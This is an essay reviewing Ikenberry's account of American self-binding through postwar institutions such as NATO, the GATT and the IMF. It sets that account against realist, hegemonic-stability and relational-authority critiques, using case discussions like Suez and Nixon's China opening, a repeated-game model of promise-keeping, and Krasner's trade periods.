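# Realist and Revisionist Critiques of the Claim That the United States Bound Itself After 1945

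## The claim that the United States bound itself after 1945

Between 1944 and 1951 the United States led the founding of international organisations and alliances that still shape trade, lending and defence across much of the world. The Second World War had exhausted the older great powers of Europe and left Germany and Japan under occupation, and no state had ever come out of so large a war so far ahead of the rest. The system Washington built is commonly called the liberal international order, though scholars dispute whether it was liberal or international.

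The self-binding account explains why a state in that position would submit to rules at all. It holds that the United States made its power acceptable to weaker states by placing itself within institutions that limited how it could use that power. An institution here is a standing set of rules that states have agreed to follow, with or without an organisation behind it. The account's main author is G. John Ikenberry, a political scientist now at Princeton. *Institutions, Strategic Restraint, and the Persistence of American Postwar Order* (Ikenberry 1998) used it to explain why America's alliances had not decayed once the Soviet Union was gone. *After Victory* (Ikenberry 2000) then turned it into a general theory of what winners do after great wars.

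Five institutions matter most to the argument. The United Nations, founded in 1945, includes nearly every state. Its Security Council can impose sanctions and authorise war, and the United States is one of five members with a permanent seat and a veto. The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank are called the Bretton Woods institutions, after the New Hampshire resort where governments designed them in 1944. The IMF lends to countries short of foreign currency and at first also oversaw fixed exchange rates, while the World Bank lends for reconstruction and development. Under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), a 1947 pact, members cut tariffs and promised to keep them down. The World Trade Organization (WTO) took over GATT's rules in 1995 and added a court-like procedure for disputes. The North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) has since 1949 committed its North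 American and European members to treat an attack on one as an attack on all. In Asia, the United States mostly signed separate security treaties with individual countries, above all Japan.

### A windfall and three choices

Ikenberry starts from the period just after a great war, when the old rules have collapsed and the winner holds what he calls a "windfall" of power. His examples are the settlements of 1648, 1713, 1815, 1919 and 1945. The winner can dominate the other states, using its strength to prevail in every dispute over who gets what. It can abandon them and go home. Or it can institutionalise, trying to turn its temporary advantage into a lasting order that they accept.

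Institutionalising is an odd choice for both strong and weak states. A state at its peak seems to have the least need to constrain itself. Weaker states ought to be wary of entangling themselves with a much stronger one, and if they expect it to decline, they might do better to wait for easier terms.

Realists, who explain world politics mainly by the distribution of power among states with no authority above them, already had two accounts of order. In one, states balance against whoever is strongest. In the other, a hegemon (a state with far more power than any other in the order it leads) uses rewards and threats to make the others comply. Ikenberry thinks both describe the winner's problem well but miss the solution, because neither explains why winners relied increasingly on institutions from 1815 onward. He also wanted to go beyond the usual liberal answer, developed by Robert Keohane,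 that institutions help states cooperate by supplying information and making cheating easier to spot. Ikenberry sees institutions as instruments of political control as well.

### How the bargain works

The mechanism begins with two fears that Western European governments had equal reason to hold in 1946. Washington might dictate to them, or it might lose interest and leave, as it had after the First World War. An American president could promise to do neither, but such a promise was easy to make, and the next president might see things differently.

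The leading state also wants something from the others, which is for them to keep their markets open and their foreign policies friendly for decades. It could get this by threats, one dispute at a time, but threats use up money and attention and win no loyalty. So it offers a trade in which it accepts limits on its power and the weaker states accept its leadership and its rules. Ikenberry calls the leader's side of the trade strategic restraint, meaning that it gives up some short-term advantage to win lasting acceptance of its position.

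In *Liberal Leviathan* (2011), Ikenberry reworked this into an account of bargaining in which states trade policy autonomy, a government's freedom to decide for itself. The value of a leading state's self-restraint depends on how much harm it could otherwise do and on whether it can credibly hold back. In his example, hardly anyone would give up anything in return for Chad's promise to restrain itself, but a superpower's promise is worth a great deal if other governments believe it. The leading state, in turn, will give up autonomy only if the weaker states' conduct matters to it and those states can keep their word.

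Institutions make the bargain last. They give weaker states a voice, since a government with a seat on an alliance council can object to a policy before Washington has settled it. They also become harder to leave or change as states adapt to them, a process called lock-in. Once ministries, armies and exporters have arranged their affairs around a set of rules, abandoning the rules means rearranging those affairs, which tends to get harder with time. Lock-in holds the weaker states to rules the leader likes. If the theory is right, it also holds the leader to those rules, which reassures the weaker states.

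Weaker states still need a reason to sign now rather than wait for the leader to decline. One reason is that until then they would have to live with an unrestrained leader. The other is that the leader takes less at first than its strength would allow, expecting to gain in later years. A weaker state may value early gains more than the leader does, so both can think they have done well.

In return, the leader spends less on enforcement, its position looks more legitimate, and the rules continue to favour it after its lead has narrowed. Ikenberry compares this last benefit to insurance. Scholars of new democracies have found that ruling parties strengthen the courts when they expect to lose an election, so that judges will protect them once they are out of office. A hegemon that expects to decline has a similar motive to write rules while it still can. Ikenberry accepts that leaders who expect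 their primacy to last indefinitely have much less reason to do so.

### The comparison with constitutions

Ikenberry's standard for judging such an order comes from domestic politics. In a country with a working constitution, the party that wins an election cannot use its majority to stay in power permanently. The losers accept defeat because their losses are limited and they may win next time. Constitutional orders, in his phrase, "limit the returns to power", meaning what a state or party can gain from being stronger than others. If the postwar institutions did this among states, then being weak in 1950 put a state at a disadvantage but did not expose it to disaster.

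Ikenberry treats this as a matter of degree. He distinguishes orders based on a balance of power, on hegemony and on constitutional limits, and he calls his own model an ideal type that no real settlement has fully matched. But a winning party in domestic politics is subject to courts and police, while the strongest state has no authority above it. Ikenberry answers that the line between domestic and international politics is less sharp than it looks, since politics inside some countries is ruthless and relations among some states are settled and consensual. That is true, but his argument still depends heavily on lock-in, because without an enforcer the leader stays inside the rules only as long as leaving would be worse for it than staying.

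### The power gap and democracy

*After Victory* argues that two variables determine how far a winning state can go in binding itself through institutions. The first is the size of the power gap. Ikenberry predicts that a larger gap makes an institutional bargain easier for the leader to strike. A very strong state has more restraint to offer and can more easily forgo short-term gains, and its weaker partners have more to fear and so more reason to agree.

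The other variable is whether the parties are democracies. Ikenberry argues that democracies make more credible promises because their decisions are visible to outsiders, foreign governments can lobby their policymakers, and institutions that link democracies are harder to dismantle.

Ikenberry tests both against three settlements. In 1815 Britain led, and the powers discussed a general guarantee of one another's security. It failed mainly because most of the governments could not bind themselves; Russia's foreign policy, for example, depended on Tsar Alexander's personal and rather eccentric views. In 1919 the main Western powers were democracies, Woodrow Wilson had large institutional plans, and the Europeans wanted an American security commitment. Ikenberry thinks a bargain was within reach, but Wilson's stubbornness and a series of missed chances prevented it. In 1945 the gap in power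 was at its widest, the leading Western states were democracies, and the institutions followed.

Three cases are few for testing two variables, and the one clear success had high levels of both, so it cannot show which of them produced the result. The 1919 failure is also awkward for the argument, since Ikenberry attributes it mostly to personalities and bad judgement, which lie outside his model. In *Pushing Restraint*, a review of the book, the historian J. M. Roberts (2001) pointed out that demobilisation dissolved American military power almost overnight in 1919, which makes it hard to say what "leading state" meant that year, and that in 1945 American primacy could not counter the Red Army in Eastern Europe. He also doubted the claim about democracy, noting that nineteenth-century European statesmen often despaired of British parliamentary governments because those governments could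 not commit their successors.

Ikenberry's later work complicates the prediction about the power gap. The United States was more dominant in East Asia after 1945 than in Western Europe, yet it accepted fewer constraints there. It joined NATO, with its joint councils and command, in Europe but signed separate bilateral treaties in Asia. In *Liberal Leviathan*, Ikenberry explains that Washington wanted less from Asia, mainly bases, and could get it without giving up much autonomy, and that Asia's mixture of regimes made elaborate commitments harder. This is reasonable, but it implies that a wide power gap can weaken the leader's motive to bargain even while it improves the leader's bargaining position. The prediction holds only where the leader badly wants something it cannot get by force.

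### The test of the 1990s

The evidence from the first four decades is ambiguous because fear of the Soviet Union gave the Western allies a separate reason to stay together. Ikenberry concedes this and therefore relies heavily on what happened after the Soviet collapse. Several realists had expected NATO to decline and Germany and Japan to act independently. Instead, the alliances survived while the American lead grew. Ikenberry (2001) noted in *American power and the empire of capitalist democracy* that between 1990 and 1998 the American economy grew by 26 per cent, Europe's by 17 and Japan's by 7, and that no coalition formed against the United States.

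The decade counts in Ikenberry's favour against anyone who expected prompt balancing, but it is weaker evidence that institutions were the cause. William Wohlforth, a realist, read the same facts as a sign that the American lead had become too large for anyone to challenge. Ikenberry's 2001 article lists several supports for the order besides institutions and democracy, including military and economic power and the ocean separating the United States from the other great powers. He also distinguishes hegemonic orders based on coercion, on converging interests and on real institutional restraints, and allies could stay quiet under any of the three.

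### "As unencumbered as possible"

In the first chapter of *After Victory*, Ikenberry writes that the United States tried to lock other states into the new postwar institutions while leaving itself "as unencumbered as possible". He argues that the institutions still "inevitably" set some limits on the United States.

*Liberal Leviathan* makes this behaviour part of the theory. Every state would like to stay free while the others are bound, and the leading state is better placed to get its way. Ikenberry draws on the sociologist Michel Crozier's work on large organisations, where each official tries to hold colleagues to precise rules while guarding his own discretion. A leading state can ask for special rights, and the United States obtained them nearly everywhere, including votes weighted by financial share in the IMF and World Bank, supreme command of NATO's combined forces, and a veto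 in the Security Council. A leading state can also insist on loose wording and opt-out clauses, or promise to consult allies while keeping the decision for itself, so that they are heard but cannot block it.

After so many exemptions, the binding that remains is modest, and the best evidence for it is in trade. Ikenberry cites Judith Goldstein and Joanne Gowa, who argue that smaller countries would not have risked opening their markets unless the United States had bound itself to the GATT. If so, Washington had to accept a limit to get what it wanted, and the limit had to be real enough for cautious governments to rely on it.

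The claim also covers less of the world than the phrase "liberal international order" suggests. Ikenberry separates rule through rules, in which the leader works within common institutions, from rule through relationships, in which it deals with clients one by one. The United States led Western Europe mostly through rules, and East Asia through a hub-and-spoke system of separate relationships. Elsewhere it backed client rulers such as the shah of Iran and the Somoza family in Nicaragua, a pattern he describes as, in many instances, "old-style imperial domination". The most defensible version of the self-binding account is therefore that the United States gave up some autonomy in its dealings with other industrial democracies in order to gain their consent.

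### How Ikenberry has revised the account

Ikenberry's *After Victory* was published in the spring of 2001. Within two years the United States had invaded Iraq over the objections of close allies, which posed a problem for his argument. In the preface to *Liberal Leviathan*, he set out two versions of his earlier claim. The strong version was that layers of institutions and alliances had bound the United States so thoroughly that it could not unbind itself. He wrote that the George W. Bush administration attempted to do so. The weaker version was that a president could try but would not want to, and would suffer for it if he did. Ikenberry wrote that the administration "may well have paid a price", and it did retreat from its policies in its last years.

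In the 2011 book, Ikenberry also changed his description of the order, calling it a hierarchical order with liberal characteristics, in which the United States provided security and open markets and enjoyed privileges in return. He conceded that the end of the Soviet Union had reduced, though not removed, Washington's incentives to bind itself, because it had less need of willing partners without a rival to lead a coalition against. Readers of the first book might have expected those incentives to grow, since the gap in power had never been wider.

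Bush had strained the order's rules, but Donald Trump, in his first term, questioned whether the order was worth having at all. Ikenberry (2017) wrote that Trump had broken with seventy years of American support for European integration and meant to rethink the trade and alliance systems. Ikenberry (2018) considered whether the problem was American leadership, which other states might replace, or liberal internationalism itself. Ikenberry's *Reflections on After victory* (2019) tested the book's arguments against what he called a "radical assault" on the order by the government that had founded it.

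By 2026 Ikenberry was still more guarded. In *John Ikenberry on whether the Liberal International Order can Survive Trump 2.0* (Maben, 2026), an interview from February, he said that a structural collapse had become more likely. He thought the second Trump administration was trying to dismantle the system, not merely stepping back from leadership. He cited Marco Rubio, who had said at his confirmation hearings as secretary of state in January 2025 that the old order no longer served the United States. Yet Ikenberry called the institutions "very hard to kill". A formal exit from NATO needs an act of Congress, although a president can hollow out the alliance. Other bodies would survive an American departure with less money or more Chinese influence, and countries such as Canada and Japan have their own reasons to keep them going until a later administration returns.

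This is a larger retreat than the calm tone suggests. In 2000 the claim was that institutions restrain the leading state, but by 2026 it is mostly that they can survive that state's hostility, which could be true even if they hardly restrain it. *Can the Liberal Order Survive America's Retreat?* (2026) describes already extensive American withdrawals from United Nations bodies and from climate and human-rights agreements. It forecasts a patchwork of regional orders around weaker universal institutions, with outright collapse less likely.

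The role of democracy in the argument has shifted as well. In *After Victory*, American democracy made American promises believable. Ikenberry told Maben that other governments now know a president like Trump can return to office, because Trump did, and that polarised societies find it harder to make lasting commitments. His remedy is for Congress to take back powers over tariffs and security that presidents now exercise by executive order. Saunders and Hyde (2025), in *The Unconstrained Future of World Order*, also connect an assault on democratic constraint to the future of American leadership abroad. If they and Ikenberry are right, much of what bound the United States was its own constitution, on which the international institutions depended.

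### Who disputes which step

Realists dispute the middle step of the argument, that institutions restrain the leading state. Schweller's *The Problem of International Order Revisited* praises Ikenberry's book but doubts its account of "binding institutions", and Charles Glaser has raised related doubts. Theorists of hegemonic stability, who hold that an open world economy depends on one dominant state willing to sustain it, attribute to American power most of what Ikenberry attributes to rules. David Lake agrees that weaker states consented, but he thinks they granted the United States a right to command in exchange for order, an arrangement quite different from a constitution.

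Other critics accept that limits existed but suspect that Washington agreed only to those that constrained it little. Some say that the Soviet threat produced the restraint. Revisionist historians, who dispute the favourable account of the postwar order, and many Chinese scholars object to the premise. They argue that the states whose fears Washington tried to calm were mostly Western, and that much of the world faced American power without any such bargain.

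## The realist case that institutions cannot hold the strongest state

The realist objection is older than *After Victory*. In the early 1990s Western governments hoped to keep the peace in Europe by extending NATO and the European Community eastwards. John Mearsheimer, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thought they were wrong to rely on institutions. In *The False Promise of International Institutions* (1994), he argued that institutions have "minimal influence on state behavior."

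### Institutions as tools of great powers

Mearsheimer begins with five assumptions. States have no authority above them. They all have some capacity to hurt one another. No state can be certain of another's intentions, which can quickly turn from benign to malign. States want above all to survive, and they think strategically about how to survive. He concludes that states will fear one another, look after themselves and try to become stronger than their rivals. They still cooperate, but each worries that its partner will cheat, or will gain more from the deal and end up stronger.

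Realists argue that the most powerful states write the rules to keep or enlarge their share of power. Mearsheimer grants that NATO helped to prevent a third world war, but he calls it "an American tool for managing power" against the Soviet threat. In his view, the balance between the two blocs kept Europe stable, and once that balance was gone, NATO would have to disappear or take a new form. In *Bound to Fail* (2019), he turned to the American-led order and argued that great powers ignore or rewrite rules that conflict with their vital interests.

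The 1994 article is about whether institutions prevent war, and it does not consider a leading state that uses them to limit itself. It still creates a difficulty for Ikenberry, because if rules mostly record what the strongest state wants, American compliance is poor evidence that they restrained anyone. But this also makes Mearsheimer's position hard to test, since he can explain compliance by saying that the rule suited Washington and violations by saying that the rule was weak.

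### Schweller's dilemma

Schweller's 2001 review essay directly challenges Ikenberry, arguing that institutions "cannot be both autonomous and capable of binding strong states". Either an institution is the strong state's instrument and can bind only weaker states, or it is independent of the strong state and has no means of binding it. Schweller defended this position in an exchange of letters, *Institutionalized Disagreement* (Jervis, Nau and Schweller, 2002). The demanding test he set there was whether institutions make powerful states do things they otherwise would not do.

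An institution needs power to enforce its rules. NATO's strength was largely American, so the United States could withhold that strength from any use against itself. An organisation without American resources could have freely condemned American conduct, but would have had very little power to stop it.

This argument is convincing about enforcement by the institution itself, but an institution with no force of its own can still give the strongest state more to lose from misconduct. A clear rule lets many governments recognise a breach at the same moment, and they can respond by withholding bases, markets or diplomatic support. Whether that deters the strongest state depends on how much it would lose and gain from the breach.

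### High stakes and the cost of a broken promise

Charles Glaser considers that calculation in *A Flawed Framework* (2019). He accepts that institutions can influence states and that a powerful state suffers some harm when it breaks an agreement. Other governments become less willing to cooperate with it, and the norm it has weakened may no longer protect its interests. But he argues that when the stakes are high enough, the gain from breaking the agreement far outweighs this harm, especially as governments usually care less about the future than the present.

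Weak states also most need the promise to hold in those cases. A European government joining NATO in 1949 could tolerate the United States failing to consult it on a secondary matter, but not abandoning it in a major war or coercing it once it had come to depend on the alliance.

A standard condition from the theory of repeated games makes the argument more exact. Suppose that a state can break a promise today for a one-time gain, B. From next year onward it loses cooperation worth c every year. Let d, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight that the state puts on next year relative to this one. The future losses are then worth dc + d²c + d³c and so on, which adds up to dc/(1 − d). The state keeps its promise if:

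B ≤ dc/(1 − d)

With d = 0.9 and c = 10, the limit is 90, so the state would keep its promise if breaking it brought a gain of 50, but not if it brought 500. It would forgo a gain of 500 only if the yearly loss rose from 10 to about 56, or if the government valued next year at 98 per cent of this one.

Ikenberry and Glaser are partly arguing about different quantities. Lock-in increases what the leading state would lose by breaking a promise, because its bases, commands and trade depend on its partners' cooperation. Glaser argues that the gain from breaking a promise has no upper limit. If keeping a promise to an ally meant nuclear war, the gain from breaking it would include the survival of American cities, and hardly any loss of cooperation could outweigh that. Both can be right. An institution may restrain the leading state against ordinary temptations and fail against extreme ones, so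 the flat claim that institutions cannot bind the strongest state goes too far.

The condition favours Ikenberry's argument in one respect, since it assumes that the allies never forgive. If they resume full cooperation after three years, the limit drops from 90 to about 24, and a gain of 50 becomes worth taking. States that rely on the leader for their defence have strong reasons to forgive quickly. Ikenberry expects a wide gap in power to make the bargain easier to strike, but it may therefore also reduce what the leader loses by breaking it.

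### Suez, flexible response and China

Schweller lists three occasions on which, in his view, Washington went against "the spirit of multilateral cooperation" among its allies. Some are considerably stronger examples than others.

The oldest case is the Suez crisis of 1956. Israel, Britain and France attacked Egypt after it nationalised the Suez Canal. President Eisenhower refused to support his allies. His administration sponsored United Nations resolutions calling for a ceasefire and withdrawal, imposed economic sanctions on Britain, and encouraged the creation of a UN force of about 6,000 to supervise the ceasefire and withdrawal.

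Suez is an awkward example of a leader ignoring its partners, because Britain and France had ignored Washington first. *How a US Suez Moment Could Hollow the US Alliance System* (2025) draws on the work of the historian Philip Zelikow, who stresses that the attack blindsided Washington. Eisenhower also responded through the UN and in defence of its rules. Suez fits Schweller's dilemma better than his complaint about unilateralism, since the UN resolutions carried weight with Britain and France largely because the strongest state backed them. It also showed that NATO membership did not protect an ally from American economic pressure.

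Flexible response was the Kennedy administration's doctrine for defending Europe. Eisenhower had relied on the threat of early and massive nuclear retaliation, but Kennedy wanted to be able to answer a Soviet attack with conventional forces and limited nuclear strikes before going further. Many Europeans feared that this would make a war on their territory more likely and the American nuclear guarantee less certain. The administration adopted the doctrine over their opposition, although NATO did not formally accept it until 1967. This example comes closest to the fear of abandonment, but Washington still promised to defend Europe and was changing only how it planned to do so.

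The third example is Richard Nixon's opening to China. In July 1971 he announced that he would visit Beijing, without consulting Japan, America's main ally in the region. The United States did not treat Japan as an equal partner. But Ikenberry himself thinks that bilateral treaties like the one with Japan placed fewer limits on the United States, so the episode does little to test his claim about Western Europe.

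Glaser agrees that these were important cases of unilateral action, but he concedes that they arguably do not address the core of the binding argument, which is that the weaker states wanted protection from the dominant state itself. The United States did not attack an ally or refuse to defend one in any of the three cases. It disregarded its allies' preferences, but its loose commitments to consult had left it free to do so.

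He thinks West Germany offers better evidence. After the war, Britain and France opposed a purely European security institution because they feared a recovered and rearmed Germany would be too strong for it to hold. They wanted American power on the continent instead. The same worry returned, perhaps briefly, at the end of the Cold War, and NATO was again the answer. The case shows that two experienced governments doubted institutional binding when their survival might depend on it. But it does not explain why they responded to the prospect of a strong Germany by inviting in a much stronger United States.

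Glaser briefly mentions another kind of case that may damage Ikenberry's argument more than any of Schweller's cases do. At times during the Cold War, Washington tried to stop allies from acquiring nuclear weapons by threatening to abandon the alliance or sharply reduce its forces. Institutional binding was meant to calm the allies' fear of abandonment, but the United States was using that fear to get its way. The threats could work only if the allies thought it could still leave.

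### Evidence that institutions matter, though mostly for other states

Keohane and Martin (1995), in *The Promise of Institutionalist Theory*, defended the liberal scholars Mearsheimer had criticised. They began with his 1990 forecast that without a Soviet threat the United States would probably leave Europe, that NATO might then disintegrate, and that the European Community would weaken. Five years later both organisations were expanding.

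They also asked why governments would spend money and reputation on bodies that make no difference. Mearsheimer had suggested that American policymakers disliked realism for ideological reasons, which is an odd explanation from a realist, since realism assumes that states are hard-headed and calculating.

Keohane and Martin claim that institutions make a difference together with power, so two situations with the same interests and military strengths can turn out differently if only one has an institution. They do not claim that NATO could have kept the peace whatever the distribution of power. They cite Ronald Mitchell's finding that treaty rules on the design of ships' tanks sharply reduced deliberate oil discharges at sea, and John Duffield's finding that NATO's norms kept conventional force levels steadier than theories based on power alone can explain. Martin's own work covers the Falklands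 War of 1982, when members of the European Community kept up sanctions against Argentina partly because the Community tied the issue to a dispute over its budget.

This evidence is enough to reject the view that institutions have no independent effect, but most of it concerns shipping rules and European governments. The United States was outside the Community, and in the Falklands case it delayed its support for Britain until fighting had broken out. The findings on the strongest state itself are less encouraging. In *World Out of Balance*, Brooks and Wohlforth set out to show that theories other than realism could identify strong external constraints on American power after the Cold War. They found instead that the theories did not have the implications scholars had attributed to them, or that little evidence supported them. Their conclusion deserves some weight because it was the opposite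 of what they had planned to write, but it is less relevant to the 1950s, when the United States had a rival and needed its allies more.

### American leaders who ignored realist advice

Ruggie (1995), in *The False Premise of Realism*, pointed out that American leaders after 1945 had repeatedly rejected advice like Mearsheimer's. George Kennan, the diplomat who became the best-known realist in government, urged Washington to bury the plans for the United Nations. He later wanted any military commitment to Europe to be specific, limited in time and dependent on circumstances. President Truman could have given one-sided guarantees or signed separate treaties with individual countries, but he chose a single pact covering every member. The United States also promoted European unity, against the realist maxim that a state should not help an ally grow into a serious competitor.

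In 2001, Schweller used Eisenhower's opposition to his allies over Suez to support a realist argument. But prominent realists had condemned that opposition in 1956, including Kennan and Hans Morgenthau, the leading academic realist of the day.

Ruggie establishes that American leaders valued institutions more than realists thought they should, but he is less convincing about how tightly those institutions bound them. He writes that NATO promised its members "equal and unqualified protection". The American Interest's *The Allies We Need* (2011) reports that the Truman administration excluded European colonies from the pledge and avoided specifying how it would respond to an attack. Ruggie himself notes that members promised only the measures they deemed necessary. The treaty thus covered all members equally but let Washington decide what help to give. Ruggie's description of the United Nations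 is even closer to what a realist would expect, because in it Roosevelt designed the security system to be used by the permanent members of the Security Council and not against them.

Some Americans did think the NATO treaty constrained the United States. Senator Robert Taft voted against it because, he said, it "binds us for twenty years" to defend any member against any attacker. His objection is evidence that the commitment looked real to people who understood American politics. But Ruggie offers no case in which an institution stopped a president from doing something he badly wanted to do, which is what Schweller's test requires.

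### Nau's objections to both sides

Henry Nau, a political scientist at George Washington University, thought that Ikenberry and Schweller each relied on a cause they did not properly explain. In the 2002 exchange, he noted that Ikenberry traces the success of institutional settlements to the size of the power gap and the presence of democracies. If so, Nau argued, power and regime type are the main causes, and Ikenberry overstates what institutions do.

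This weakens Ikenberry's case but does not settle it, because the conditions that produce an institution need not explain everything that happens afterwards. Keohane and Martin had already conceded that institutions respond to underlying conditions, and that researchers rarely, if ever, see an institution change while everything else stays the same. They suggested looking for periods when conditions change quickly and institutions do not. The 1990s, which Ikenberry uses as his test, were such a period, but the two causes that Nau emphasises also survived the Soviet collapse.

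Nau also objected to Schweller's explanation of why America's allies had not combined against it after the Cold War. If institutions did not protect the allies from American power, Schweller needed another reason. He cited "the benign nature of American intentions", adding that the United States had little history of imperialism or greedy expansion. Yet he also held that great powers tend to expand when they can. Nau argued that Schweller was appealing to shared democratic values, which realism does not supply.

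Schweller replied that the United States had expanded its influence by enlarging NATO and sending troops to Haiti, Somalia, the Persian Gulf and the Balkans, which did not look like the behavior of a bound hegemon. He added that nobody knows how to measure a state's identity, and that American democracy had coexisted with both isolationism and activism, and with both protection and free trade. These are fair points against Nau's theory, but they do not explain why the allies felt safe. To explain that, Schweller still has to appeal to American goodwill, and on Mearsheimer's assumptions no prudent state should stake its security on another's goodwill.

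Glaser is in a better position because his realism treats information about a state's motives as a cause alongside its power. He argues that Western Europeans accepted American troops in their countries because the Soviet Union was a greater danger and they had few good alternatives. They also judged American intentions to be benign, partly because the United States was a democracy and partly because it had long been reluctant to get involved in European security. That judgement provided much of the reassurance that Ikenberry credits to institutions, and it could change if the allies came to see a different kind of government in Washington.

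## Power as the source of order: hegemonic stability and relational authority

Like Glaser, hegemonic stability theory and theories of relational authority explain American leadership without institutional binding. In both, a dominant state supplies order, much as a government supplies police and courts, and other states can accept its lead for that reason. If either is right, the rules that the United States accepted after 1945 may have mattered much less than the goods it provided.

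### A lender and market of last resort

Hegemonic stability theory grew out of *The World in Depression* (1973), in which the economist Charles Kindleberger tried to explain why the slump of the 1930s was so deep and long. Before 1914, he argued, Britain had kept its market open when other countries had unsold goods, lent abroad when business was slack, and supplied cash during financial panics. By 1931 it was too weak to do these things, and the United States was strong enough but unwilling. American lending abroad had dried up from 1928, and Congress raised tariffs in 1930.

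Kindleberger treated a calm financial system as a public good, meaning that it benefits every trading country whether or not that country has paid for it. Each country would therefore rather leave the cost to others. But a very large economy gains so much from stability that it can sensibly pay the whole cost itself. Kindleberger concluded that a stable world economy needs one country to stabilise it.

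### Krasner's six periods

In *State Power and the Structure of International Trade* (1976), Stephen Krasner applied a related argument to trade and tested it. He assumed that governments want political power, national income, economic growth and social stability. A dominant economy can expect all four from open trade. It is productive enough to win foreign markets and large enough that imports disturb only a small part of it. It also depends on trade less than its partners do, so it can threaten to cut off trade, which would hurt them more. Krasner therefore expected trade to be open when one state was far ahead.

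He judged openness by tariffs, trade relative to the size of national economies, and how concentrated trade was within regions. He then compared openness with the leading states' incomes and their shares of world trade and investment.

| Period | Distribution of power | Trade | Fits the theory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1820–1879 | Britain pulling ahead | Opening | Yes |
| 1880–1900 | British lead shrinking | Closing somewhat | Yes |
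| 1900–1913 | British lead still shrinking | Opening | No |
| 1919–1939 | United States the largest economy | Closing | No |
| 1945–1960 | United States far ahead | Opening | Yes |
| 1960 to the mid-1970s | American lead narrowing | Still open | No |

Hegemonic stability theory fit only three of the six periods Krasner examined, so he added domestic politics to the explanation. Britain's bankers and exporters had grown strong under free trade and kept it going after Britain's lead had faded. American firms and politicians were used to protection, and only the Depression and a world war changed their minds.

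This closely resembles lock-in, except that it happens inside the leading state and needs no treaty. It supports Ikenberry's view that a policy can outlast the power that produced it. But it also offers a rival explanation for America's attachment to open trade after 1960, which may have owed more to domestic exporters and banks than to the GATT. A later paper, *Realism and Postwar US Trade Policy*, found only a weak link between the distribution of power and either the general openness of American policy or the pattern of industries it protected.

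### Gilpin and the two kinds of hegemon

Robert Gilpin's *War and Change in World Politics* (1981) extended the argument from economics to the whole international order. In Gilpin's account, the strongest state governs through its power and its prestige, meaning a reputation for strength that leads other states to obey it without a fight. The rules serve its interests. But the leader has to pay for armies and allies, its technology spreads to competitors, and its citizens come to consume more and invest less. Rivals grow faster, until the rules reflect a distribution of power that no longer exists. In the past, a great war has usually decided which state would write the new rules.

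Ikenberry borrows Gilpin's picture of postwar settlements. Gilpin thinks the order decays as the leading state's power declines, but Ikenberry thinks well-made institutions can slow or prevent the decay.

Kindleberger's hegemon is benevolent. It provides order at its own expense, and smaller countries benefit without contributing. Gilpin's is more coercive. It provides order but makes other states contribute, for instance by charging for protection or closing its market to states that refuse. Duncan Snidal's *The Limits of Hegemonic Stability Theory* (1985) showed that weaker states do very well under a benevolent hegemon but may be worse off under a coercive one than with no hegemon at all. The stability of a coercive order is therefore no evidence that weaker states welcome it.

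### Whether order needs a single supplier

Snidal also denied that the supplier must be a single state. Suppose an emergency lending fund costs 60 a year. A state that gains 80 a year from the fund will pay for it alone. Later that state declines and gains only 40, while two others grow and gain 35 and 25. None of them would pay 60 alone, but together they gain 100, so all three can benefit by sharing the cost. The first state's decline may even help cooperation, because the two rising states can no longer count on someone else to pay.

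Bargaining over the shares can still fail, and it gets harder as the number of contributors grows. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, expects any restored or new order to come from cooperation among middle powers, from regional institutions, or from networks of officials, companies and campaigning groups. This is the kind of cooperation Snidal thought possible, but with many more members than he had in mind.

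In *After Hegemony* (1984), Keohane accepted that American dominance had helped create the postwar economic rules but argued that they could outlast it. Creating the rules took years of negotiation, but maintaining them takes little effort, and members still need the information and predictability they provide. Even Glaser partly agrees. He writes that an established order is hard to re-create, so in the short term a state can usually follow its rules or violate them but cannot replace them, though a sufficiently powerful state may be able to revise them in the longer term. On this view, the United States is constrained for a while by arrangements it could eventually change.

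### Where the predictions differ

Hegemonic stability theory and the self-binding account both predict a stable order when the leading state is far more powerful than other states. The 1990s, Ikenberry's main test, were such a period, so they cannot distinguish between the two theories.

If the order rests on the leader's power, it should weaken as the leader's advantage narrows, regardless of its treaties, whereas an order that rests on institutions restraining the leader should last longer. The final period in Krasner's study counts against the simple version of the power theory, because trade stayed open as the American lead shrank. But it is not clear evidence for self-binding, since Keohane's explanation requires only useful rules, which may do little to restrain the leader.

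Broken promises are another way to tell the accounts apart. If the United States breaks a rule but keeps supplying markets and credit, a country that mainly wants those benefits can tolerate the breach, but one that joined because the rules limited American power has still lost something. The United States did this in 1971, when it ended the dollar's convertibility into gold. The second Trump administration is a less useful test because it has attacked the rules and reduced what the United States supplies at the same time.

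### Order in exchange for compliance

Hegemonic stability theorists explain why a dominant state might supply order, but most say little about whether others think it has a right to lead. The political scientist David Lake put that right at the centre of his theory. *Regional hierarchy* (Lake 2009) defines political authority as "rightful or legitimate rule". When a ruler with authority issues a command, its subjects believe they have a duty to comply.

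Lake thinks authority can grow out of an exchange as well as from law, and he calls this kind relational authority. The dominant state provides security for people and property and some assurance that others will keep their agreements. In return, weaker states comply with the demands needed to maintain this order and accept them as legitimate. Most scholars of international relations assume instead that authority comes from law. Lake's example is Arnold Schwarzenegger, who gained the powers of California's governor by winning a lawful election. No law gives one state such powers over another, so on this view states have no authority over each other.

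This kind of authority covers only some subjects. A government may accept that Washington can forbid it to ally with a rival and still reject an order to join an American war. The relationship is more hierarchical when the dominant state can rightfully give orders on more subjects. Lake's book *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009) places colonies and modern alliances on one scale, according to how much sovereignty the weaker side has ceded.

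### Measuring hierarchy

A feeling of duty is hard to observe, so Lake uses four indicators of America's position between 1950 and 2000. Two concern security:

- *Troops.* He divides the number of American troops in a country by its population. Troops give Washington influence over the host's security policy and can draw the host into American wars.
- *Outside alliances.* He counts a country's alliance partners that are not also allies of the United States, adds the country itself, and divides one by the total. A country with no outside partners scores 1, and a country with three scores a quarter. A country with no American alliance scores zero.

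The economic pair works in a similar way:

- *Currency.* A four-step scale runs from a floating exchange rate to the adoption of the dollar or something close to it.
- *Trade dependence.* He takes a country's trade with the United States as a share of its economy and subtracts the matching shares for the other permanent members of the Security Council.

Lake scales each indicator against its highest value in 1995 and adds the two indicators in each pair. That year Panama was the most subordinate country in security and Canada in economics.

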